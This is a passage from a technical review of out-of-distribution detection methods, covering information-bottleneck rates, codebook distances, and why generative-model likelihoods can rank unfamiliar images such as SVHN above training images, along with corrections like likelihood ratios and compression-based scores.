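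The two studies report very different results for the same method. In 2018, thresholding a VIB's rate failed to detect 27.3% of digits and 34.4% of upside-down clothes, while in 2020 the same test with VIB₄ detected all of both. Fischer's 2020 study used a slightly larger code and more Gaussians in the marginal, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

Both tests also rely on a single training set of small greyscale images of clothing. Noise and digits differ from clothing in almost every respect, and the mirrored images contain only familiar clothes. No OOD set contained a new type of garment photographed in the same style, although a deployed clothing classifier would probably encounter one. The tests can't show whether a marginal that fits the codes of ten types of clothing would also fit those of colour photographs, which vary in background, lighting and viewpoint.

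### A new class from the same source

Gondkar, Radha and Deng (2026), in *VNDUQE*, tested the detection of new classes by leaving one digit out of MNIST. They intend the method for detecting structural defects, where a classifier given an unfamiliar defect should request another simulation, which can take hours or days. They trained only on MNIST. In the main experiment, they trained a VIB on every digit except 8, with a 256-dimensional code, a standard Gaussian marginal and β = 0.001.

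The rate was far higher on noise than on digits. It averaged 16 nats on test images of the nine familiar digits, 4,939 nats on Gaussian noise and 8,987 nats on uniform noise. This gap depended on the penalty on the rate. In a network trained without it (β = 0), the rate averaged 3,061 nats on familiar digits and 3,379 nats on Gaussian noise, a difference of only about 10%.

The held-out 8s had an average rate of 13.4 nats, lower than the average for familiar digits. Gondkar and colleagues suggest that the encoder had learned to represent loops from 0, 6 and 9, and so could encode an 8 at a low rate. The classifier had not been trained on any digit with two stacked loops, and its predictions for the 8s were uncertain. The entropy of those predictions therefore detected the 8s with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 68.8% for the rate. The 68.8% may overstate how well the rate detects 8s. Since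 the 8s had a lower average rate, they could have higher rates than familiar digits 68.8% of the time only if the familiar digits' rates had a long upper tail. Otherwise, the sign of the score must have been reversed for this comparison.

A second experiment held out each of the ten digits in turn and trained for fewer epochs. Entropy's AUROC averaged 90.7% and varied little. The rate's AUROC averaged 72.6% and ranged from 50.9%, about chance, when the held-out digit was 0, to 84.4% when it was 9. This reverses the 2018 result, in which the rate had a higher AUROC than entropy on every OOD set. The likely reason is that none of the 2018 OOD sets contained a new class made of familiar parts.

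Entropy in turn failed on noise, with AUROCs of 56.1% and 51.3%. Gondkar and colleagues therefore use two thresholds and reject an input if its rate or its entropy is too high. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of ID inputs. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for this rule, for rate and entropy alone, and for the top softmax probability of the network trained at β = 0.

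| OOD set | Top probability, β = 0 | Rate | Entropy | Rate or entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out 8s | 89.4 | 68.8 | 94.1 | 86.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.8 | 100.0 | 56.1 | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise | 88.4 | 100.0 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.2 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 94.7 |
| Average | 85.0 | 87.4 | 72.4 | 95.3 |

Gondkar and colleagues report two main results: an average AUROC of 95.3%, and the rejection of 92% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 60% for the top probability. They treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their 92% true positive rate corresponds to an FPR95 of 8% in the convention used here.

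Noise accounts for half of that average. On the held-out 8s, the combined rule had a lower AUROC than entropy alone and even than the uncompressed network's top probability. At the 5% setting, however, it rejected 77.6% of the 8s, compared with 70.5% for top probability. The combined rule may also reject more than 5% of ID inputs. If each threshold alone rejects 5%, the two together reject between 5%, if both reject the same inputs, and 10%, if they have no rejections in common. They would reject 9.75% if the two scores were independent.

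### Colour photographs

The rate did much worse on colour photographs in the main published comparison. Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained a VIB with a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs from a hundred other classes). The results are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Detector trained on CIFAR-10 | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 |
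|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| VIB | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | 98.6 | 92.2 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the rate had beaten an ordinary classifier's entropy on every OOD set, but here the VIB was more than 20 points behind an ordinary classifier on both OOD sets. Its classification accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary classifier, so it had not collapsed in the way Fischer saw with VIB₀. Its result against SVHN had an uncertainty of 8.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary classifier, which suggests that the VIB's performance depended heavily on the training run.

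This VIB may not have been the strongest possible. Its marginal had only ten Gaussians, compared with 200 in the 2018 network, and its training used one sample of the code per image. The test comes from a paper proposing a competing method, which attributes the result to earlier bottleneck methods being unable to represent large and complex datasets adequately. A better marginal might recover some of the loss, but the test shows that good results on clothing images don't automatically carry over to other datasets.

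*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers only indirect evidence about the rate, because it does not threshold the rate itself. It scores how unusual an image's values are on five statistics, one of which is the rate of a variational autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct images without labels. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate appeared to separate OOD images much better than the log-likelihood did. For CIFAR-10, the study used a different kind of generative model, which has no rate.

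### Distances to a codebook

The Distance Aware Bottleneck is the closest successor to the rate among these detectors. It thresholds the weighted average of KL divergences described earlier. If D_k is the divergence from the input's code distribution to codebook entry k and π_k is the share of training inputs assigned to that entry, the weight on it is

w_k = π_k e^(−αD_k) / Σ_j π_j e^(−αD_j),

and the score is Σ_k w_k D_k. The parameter α controls how strongly the weights favour near entries. Suppose there are two equally used entries, at distances of 2 and 10 nats, and α = 1. The weights are then 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the score is 2.003 nats.

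This score is closely related to the rate under a mixture. For α = 1, the rate measured against the mixture Σ_k π_k q_k, where q_k is the Gaussian of entry k, can be no larger than

Σ_k w_k D_k + Σ_k w_k log(w_k / π_k).

The first term is the codebook score, and the second is the information needed to specify which entry the input belongs to. With ten equally used entries, the second term is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. It is almost the same for every input that clearly belongs to one entry, so it barely changes their ranking. When the entries are well separated, the bound is also nearly exact. The change of formula alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between 71.5% and 98.6% against SVHN. Much of the improvement probably comes from how training fits the entries to the data.

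Apostolopoulou and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, with an 80-dimensional code and a codebook of 1,000 entries. They took the OOD images from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images designed to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers. The method's AUROC was 74.3%, compared with 64.2% for an ensemble of five networks. An AUROC of 74.3% means that a randomly chosen OOD image would rank below a randomly chosen ID image about a quarter of the time. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only the layers added on top, the AUROC was 73.2%, so most of the benefit is available without retraining a large model.

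The codebook distance is much better than the 2018 rate at finding classification errors. On CIFAR-10 it separated wrong from right predictions with an AUROC of 93.0%, just below the ensemble's 95.1%. Misclassified test images tended to lie further from the codebook than correctly classified ones, but closer than images from CIFAR-100. For the ImageNet error test, the training objective also pushed misclassified training images away from the codebook. This sensitivity to errors is useful for rejecting any unreliable prediction, but it makes a large distance harder to interpret as a sign that the source of the data has changed, because difficult images from the original source can also lie far from the codebook.

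### The bottleneck as a way to design features

Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use an information bottleneck but don't threshold a rate at all. They start from the features Z in a trained classifier's penultimate layer and look for modified features Z̃ that make ID and OOD inputs easy to separate. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of Z̃ for ID and OOD inputs, and let Y now indicate whether an input is ID or OOD. They maximise

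KL[p₁ || p₀] + KL[p₀ || p₁] − a(I(Z;Z̃) − b I(Z̃;Y)),

where a and b are positive weights. The two KL divergences push the distributions apart, and the bottleneck term limits what else Z̃ retains.

Mondal and colleagues solved for the best function to apply to each feature under three assumptions about the OOD distribution, and the solutions had similar shapes. With heavy-tailed OOD distributions, the best function sets small feature values to zero, and with a strong bottleneck it flattens large ones. For practical use, they replaced the exact solution with a piecewise linear function. The detector applies this function to each feature, recomputes the logits, and thresholds the energy score, −log Σ_k e^(f_k), which is high when all the logits are low.

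On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, the method lowered the average FPR95 over eight OOD sets from 61.0% with unmodified features to 35.8%, and raised the AUROC from 81.0% to 89.4%. It was less effective with two vision transformers, with FPR95s of 67.7% and 66.7%. A competing method that prunes and rescales features inside the network had a slightly lower FPR95 on ResNet-50, at 34.7%, but accepted over 99% of OOD images with both transformers.

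Unlike the rate, this method needs examples of OOD inputs to tune the function. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues used images of Gaussian noise, which were not among the eight test sets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used ID images from the CIFAR test data and part of iSUN, a collection of scene photographs that is also one of the eight test sets. The CIFAR results, such as an FPR95 of 24.1% for one network trained on CIFAR-10, are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

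They also examined how strong the bottleneck should be, using ImageNet photographs with five levels of added noise as the OOD inputs. The best function applied more compression when these inputs were noisier. So the right amount of compression depended on the OOD inputs, which the user of a detector usually doesn't know in advance.

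## Using a generative model's likelihood, and why it can rank inputs backwards

The likelihood score, −log p(x), comes from a generative model trained on ID data, and neither training nor scoring needs labels. The calculation depends on the type of model.

### Computing the score

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of pixel values x₁, …, x_T and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the image, so

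−log p(x) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

If the model assigns probabilities ½, ¼ and ⅛ to an input's three values, the score is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Papers usually divide by the number of values, which gives 2 bits per dimension here. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. PixelCNN and PixelCNN++ are autoregressive image models, and the same formula applies to text in GPT-style language models.

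A normalizing flow passes x through an invertible function f to get a code z of the same size, and places a simple density p_z on the codes, usually a standard Gaussian. Because f stretches some regions and squeezes others, the change-of-variables formula includes a correction for volume:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. Take a single number, f(x) = 2x and a standard Gaussian p_z. The input x = 0.5 maps to z = 1, where −log p_z is 1.42 nats. The volume term is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the score is 0.73 nats.

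For an image, J has over nine million entries, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. An affine coupling layer copies half of the values unchanged and feeds them to networks that compute a scale and a shift for each of the others. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow, the flow in most of the experiments below, uses these layers.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder e(z|x), a marginal m(z) and a decoder p(x|z) that reconstructs the input from its code. The exact likelihood is an integral over all codes, so in practice one computes a bound:

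−log p(x) ≤ E[−log p(x|z)] + KL[e(z|x) || m(z)].

The first term is the distortion, the description length of the input once its code is known. The second is the rate, which has the same formula as in a VIB. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence of e(z|x) from the model's exact distribution of codes given x. This gap can differ between inputs, so the bound may rank two inputs differently than their true likelihoods do. Averaging over several codes inside the logarithm tightens the bound.

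The distortion usually makes up most of the total. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST and gave it MNIST digits. The reconstructed digits were barely recognisable, but their pixel-by-pixel distortion was close to that of clothes. A 16-sample likelihood bound had an AUROC of 42.3% on the digits, compared with 87.1% for the rate alone. When Choi and colleagues altered images to raise their likelihood, the likelihood's AUROC fell to 0.1% while the rate's was 100%, because the alteration mainly reduced the distortion. On upside-down clothes, however, the likelihood did better than the rate, with an AUROC of 66.8% compared with 58.6%.

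### The reversal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether OOD images have lower likelihoods. They trained a small version of Glow on each of several datasets, then scored test images from the same dataset and from another with the same image size. The results are average scores in bits per dimension. The last column shows the score for the same images under a Glow trained on the second dataset.

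| Glow trained on | Its own test images | OOD test images | OOD images under their own Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |

The CIFAR-10 model gave SVHN house numbers a score 1.075 bits per dimension lower than its own test images, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so outliers did not cause the difference. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 8.3% for this pair with both Glow and PixelCNN++. Reversing the sign would give 91.7%, but the reversed score would accept random noise, which the original score detects perfectly.

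Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and VAEs. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. The reversal did not occur in the other direction; a Glow trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists this "likelihood paradox" as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores.

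### The variance argument

In an ordinary Glow, SVHN images had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images because of the volume term. Their values of p_z were slightly lower, as one would hope, but their larger volume terms more than made up for this. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

To explain this, they approximated log p(x) by a second-order expansion around the mean of the data. If the ID distribution p* and the OOD distribution q have the same mean, the difference in average log-likelihood is

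E_q[log p(x)] − E_{p*}[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_{p*})),

where Σ_q and Σ_{p*} are the covariances and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. In one dimension with a standard Gaussian model, H = −1. Inputs with mean 0 and variance 0.5, instead of 1, then have an average log-likelihood 0.25 nats higher than the ID inputs. Over 3,072 independent coordinates, the advantage is 768 nats.

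For the constant-volume Glow, the estimated advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixels. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of p_z. Since squares cannot be negative, the formula predicts a reversal for almost any weights. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The formula also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, which Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed.

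The expansion is crude, and this formula covers only constant-volume flows. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added slight noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The reversal disappeared, although the pixel variance hardly changed and remained well below CIFAR-10's. They conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the reversal.

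That result counts against comparing the variance of individual pixels, but less clearly against an argument that uses the full covariance. Under a Gaussian model, a deviation of a given size raises the score more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. Adding noise of variance 0.0001 in both directions raises the total variance by 0.02%, but it raises the average score by half a nat, almost all of it from the second direction. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so fine differences between them are low-variance directions, where slight noise raises the score a lot. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, likewise attribute the failure of likelihood scores partly to low-variance directions, which may contain little information about the overall structure of an image.

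Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, showed that the reversal doesn't require a deep network. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 2% for detecting SVHN images.

### Entropy and divergence

The average score of inputs from a distribution Q under a model p_θ has two parts:

E_Q[−log p_θ(x)] = H(Q) + KL[Q || p_θ].

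The second shop's average code length was a sum of this kind. The same formula holds for the ID distribution P, so OOD inputs have the lower average score whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > KL[Q || p_θ] − KL[P || p_θ].

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) use this decomposition from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

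A Glow model trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN images, so their entropy is at most about that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 for the same images, so the mismatch between that model and the SVHN distribution adds at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. This raises the score of SVHN images considerably, but their lower entropy compared with CIFAR-10 images reduces it by more.

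The competing explanations of the reversal disagree about whether an accurate model would show it too.

### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be one that almost never occurs. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ½‖x‖².

The all-zero point has the lowest possible score. For a random sample, ‖x‖² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With d = 3,072, the all-zero point scores 1,536 nats lower than an average sample, while the standard deviation of sample scores is only 39 nats. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, because the shell has vastly more volume than the region near the centre, even though its density is lower. A one-sided threshold on density that accepts the shell also accepts every point closer to the origin.

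Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that SVHN images, like the all-zero point, lie in a region of high density but outside the typical set. This would explain why a model can assign house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images yet never generate them. The image counterpart of the all-zero point is a constant image, and the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave constant images 0.589 bits per dimension, the lowest of any inputs in the 2018 tests.

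Wang and colleagues found some support for this account. When they scored images by how far the likelihood lay from the ID median in either direction, their Gaussian's AUROC rose from 2% to 76% against SVHN but fell from 77% to 69% against CelebA.

A direct test in Glow's code space gave poor results. Choi and colleagues found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54 from the origin, so even the ID images were closer to the origin than the shell where they should have been. Distance from the shell had an AUROC of 74.4% against SVHN, 22.9% against CelebA and 12.3% against small ImageNet photographs. These results show that Glow's codes are too far from Gaussian for the simple version of the test, but they don't refute the typical-set account for the true distribution of images.

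Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is an arbitrary standard. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads. It is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set excludes it. Replacing a 75-head sequence in the set with all heads would keep the set the same size and raise its probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability cannot justify rejecting all heads. A suspicion that the coin has two heads could justify it, but the typical set includes no such assumption about the alternative.

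Zhang and colleagues also prove that for any score computed from a single input, some OOD distribution makes it no better than guessing. In one example, they take samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and rotate each about the origin until it lies on one diagonal line. The rotated samples follow a different distribution, but each keeps its distance from the origin and therefore its density under the Gaussian, so the likelihood and the typicality test both have an AUROC of 50%.

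### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues compared the likelihoods of many datasets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by images of handwritten characters, digits and clothes, which have large empty backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. The AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs by their low likelihood was 2.4% for single-colour images, 0.1% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-100, 60.9% for traffic signs and 100% for noise.

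They then varied complexity directly by replacing blocks of pixels in noise images with their average colour, using larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across datasets, the correlation between the log-likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 and the size of the losslessly compressed image file was below −0.9. A file compressor that wasn't trained on CIFAR-10 would therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the trained model.

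The same ordering appears within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood and compared the ranking with one based on JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also found that complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models.

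iGPT and Glow largely keep their bias towards assigning higher likelihoods to simple images even when the training set contains none. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on only the CIFAR-10 image with the lowest likelihood, a very complex one, and the new rankings had correlations of at least 0.94 with the original for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13, and seemed to rank images by their resemblance to the training image. Part of Glow's bias comes from its architecture, since even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48, whereas an untrained iGPT had almost none.

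A plausible explanation is that any model of photographs has to learn that neighbouring pixels tend to match, so an image made mostly of smooth areas takes few bits to encode, whatever it depicts. This would also explain why the effect runs only one way, because CIFAR-10 images are more complex than house numbers and still take many bits to encode under a model trained on SVHN. But while complexity explains which images benefit, it doesn't show whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would favour them too.

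### Errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many draws. The true density of such images is then zero, and KL[Q || P] is infinite. No difference in entropy can outweigh an infinite divergence, so they conclude that a model that ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10 images must be wrong.

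An error of this kind can be very hard to detect in training. Suppose that a source produces a million images with equal probability, and that there are 100 OOD images it never produces. A perfect model gives each ID image a probability of 10⁻⁶, for an average score of 13.8155 nats. If the model instead shifts a total probability of 0.0001 to the OOD images, each of them gets 10⁻⁶, which is slightly more than any ID image now has, so the ranking is reversed. Yet the average ID score rises only to 13.8156 nats, and the model generates an OOD image only once in 10,000 draws on average. This is possible because the OOD set is so much smaller than the ID set. Real datasets may be similar, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

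Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to give low likelihoods to particular OOD images without lowering its likelihoods on ID images. So models that fit the training data equally well can give very different likelihoods to OOD images, and ordinary training happens to produce one that gives simple images higher likelihoods. This is good evidence that the ID data do not determine the ranking, but it doesn't establish the true density of a house-number image.

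If the source could produce the OOD images, even a perfect model might be a poor detector. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating one trained Glow as the true source and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the source less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA images with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the source's density. They regard this as an awkward consequence of the typical-set account, which has to assume that the source can produce the OOD images.

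The assumption of no overlap is untestable, as they acknowledge. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images would make every combination of pixel values possible. However, the noise only makes the zero probabilities positive, and may leave the ranking intact. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and a house number differs from everything the source can produce by 20 levels per value, the difference lowers the house number's log-likelihood by 3,072 × 20² / 2, or about 614,000 nats, even relative to the nearest image, which is far more than SVHN's entropy advantage.

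The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted assigns a higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, as expected under the typical-set account. But it is also a very inaccurate model of CIFAR-10, so this result is not enough to choose between the accounts.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more general objection, which applies even to perfect models. Expressing the data in different coordinates changes the densities, even when no information is lost. Let x follow a standard Gaussian, and let u = Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a sample is below x. The point x = 0 has a score of 0.92 nats and x = 3 has a score of 5.42, so a detector with a threshold of 3 nats accepts the first and rejects the second. In the new coordinate, the points are u = 0.5 and u ≈ 0.9987, and both scores are zero because u is uniform between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere in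 that interval, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate any two points.

They also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible transformation after which the density at each point equals s(x). It only has to stretch one coordinate where the density should fall and squeeze it where the density should rise.

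Images have no uniquely correct coordinates either. If we store each brightness v, between 0 and 1, as √v, the score changes by −log(2√v) for each value. The difference in score between an image with brightness 0.04 throughout and one with brightness 0.64 throughout then shifts by log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per value, or about 4,260 nats over 3,072 values. That is larger than the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is about 2,290 nats. In the entropy inequality, such a change alters H(P) − H(Q) but not the divergences. The rate is a divergence, so rewriting the code z in other coordinates doesn't affect it.

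The choice of coordinates can't be the only cause of the reversal. The formal argument concerns continuous densities, but the PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested showed the same reversal. That model assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling the values doesn't change their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still reject inputs that the source cannot produce. The formal argument still means that low density alone never proves that an input is foreign.

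### Tabular data

The reversal is rare in tabular data. Kim and colleagues compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus the anomalies. The flow's likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for the next best method. Its AUROC was below 50% on only one dataset (46.5%), where eight of the other detectors also scored below 50%.

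Kim and colleagues also propose a formal test for a reversal. Most of the other detectors must outperform the likelihood, and each one that does must do so by more than a set margin. No dataset met these conditions at any margin they considered meaningful. But a dataset fails the test if even one detector outperforms the likelihood only narrowly, so the number of AUROCs below 50% is stronger evidence. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

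They attribute the difference between tables and images to the tables' fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. When they reduced images to a smaller number of nearly independent components, the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. The ranking was still reversed, so the number of dimensions explains only part of the difference. To assess correlation, they estimated how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. The estimate was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four of the tables.

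Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on normal credit-card transactions, and its likelihood separated fraudulent transactions from normal ones with an AUROC of 94.6%. A classifier trained on known fraud reached 99.1%.

### Text

For text, the usual likelihood score is a language model's perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})),

where the x_t are now tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Dividing by T matters because every additional token adds to the total score, so without it a long ordinary document would look more unusual than a short strange one.

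*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model likelihoods with scores based on a classifier's confidence, on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting background shifts, such as a change of genre. It was worse at detecting semantic shifts, such as new classes, probably because a new topic in a familiar style leaves most words about as predictable as before. Both kinds of score generally failed on challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose the weaknesses of language-understanding models.

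On new topics, the detector therefore mostly loses sensitivity, rather than strongly reversing the ranking as it does with house numbers. Repetitive text may come closer to reversing it, because once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can predict the next repetition with near certainty, and the perplexity approaches its minimum of 1. Lu and colleagues describe repetitive strings with high likelihoods as the textual counterpart of simple images, but they measured only images.

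## Correcting the likelihood score

The score −log p(x) combines how poorly an input fits the training data with how much detail it contains. Most remedies for the reversal estimate the contribution of detail and subtract it from the score. Others reject any input whose likelihood, or a related statistic, is unusual for ID data, even if the likelihood is high. Papers on these methods usually report AUROC and seldom FPR95, so their results don't show how many OOD inputs would pass a strict threshold.

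### Dividing by a background model

A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will receive DNA from species that were undiscovered when it was trained. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive model on DNA from known bacteria, and its likelihood detected new ones with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown species can easily have the same GC-content as a known one.

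They therefore divide the likelihood by that of a background model, p₀, which should capture only such general statistics. With higher meaning more unusual, the score is

s(x) = −log p(x) + log p₀(x).

To train p₀, Ren and colleagues corrupt the ID sequences by randomly choosing letters, each with probability μ, and replacing them with different letters picked at random. They usually set μ between 0.1 and 0.2. This destroys specific patterns but leaves much of the composition intact. Where both models give a letter the same probability, their terms cancel. Suppose at one position p gives G a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other three letters, while p₀ gives each letter 0.25. A G then contributes −log(0.9/0.25) = −1.28 nats to the score, and any other letter contributes 2.01 nats.

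The ratio also cancels the entropy that helps to produce the reversal. Averaged over inputs from any distribution Q,

E_Q[s(x)] = KL[Q || p] − KL[Q || p₀],

because H(Q) is part of both average code lengths. A change of coordinates shifts both log-densities equally, so it has no effect either. But the second divergence can cause a new reversal. If p₀ fits the OOD inputs very badly, it lowers their scores, possibly below those of ID inputs.

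The main drawback of the likelihood ratio is that it needs a second model of the same size. Ren and colleagues found that the ratio clearly outperformed raw likelihood on both genomes and images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested a likelihood ratio with normalizing flows on ten pairs of image datasets. Compared with raw likelihood, it raised the AUROC from 2.6% to 85.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 97.9% to 8.7% for MNIST digits against clothes.

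### Subtracting a compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the background model. A file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−n), so a lossless compressor is in effect a model of images in general. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension and D is the number of values, the score is

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The correction has no parameters to tune and requires compressing each image file once. The invented figures below, in bits per dimension, show how it can undo a reversal.

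| Image | −(1/D) log₂ p(x) | L(x) | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID: a dog in long grass | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| OOD: a smooth house number | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

On raw likelihood, the house number looks more normal than the dog by 1.2 bits per dimension, or nearly 3,700 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. The model uses 1.2 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor on the dog, which is the kind of image it has learned, but only 0.4 fewer on the house number. After the correction, the house number therefore looks more unusual than the dog by 0.8 bits per dimension, and a threshold of −0.8 accepts the dog and rejects the house number.

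With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% against SVHN and from 60.9% to 93.1% against traffic signs, while the AUROC against random noise stayed at 100%. With PixelCNN++ on harder dataset pairs, the correction raised the AUROC only from 52.6% to 53.5% against CIFAR-100 and lowered it from 64.2% to 58.9% against small ImageNet photographs.

Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, which favours the detector. Glow's corrected score separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 61.8%, when 50% would be ideal. Overfitting therefore probably accounts for some of the 73.6% AUROC it achieved against CIFAR-100.

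The correction works only if the model's saving over the compressor is largest on ID images. Suppose that a model trained on portraits needs 2.6 bits per value for a portrait and 3.9 for a cluttered street scene, while the compressor needs 3.6 and 5.3. The raw scores rank the two images correctly, but the corrected scores are −1.0 and −1.4, so the street scene now looks more in-distribution than the portrait. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports such a reversal with PNG files and a continuous normalizing flow, a newer type of flow that gradually turns noise into images. For a flow trained on CelebA portraits, the correction cut the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 72.8% to 22.4%.

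### Using several models, or retraining one

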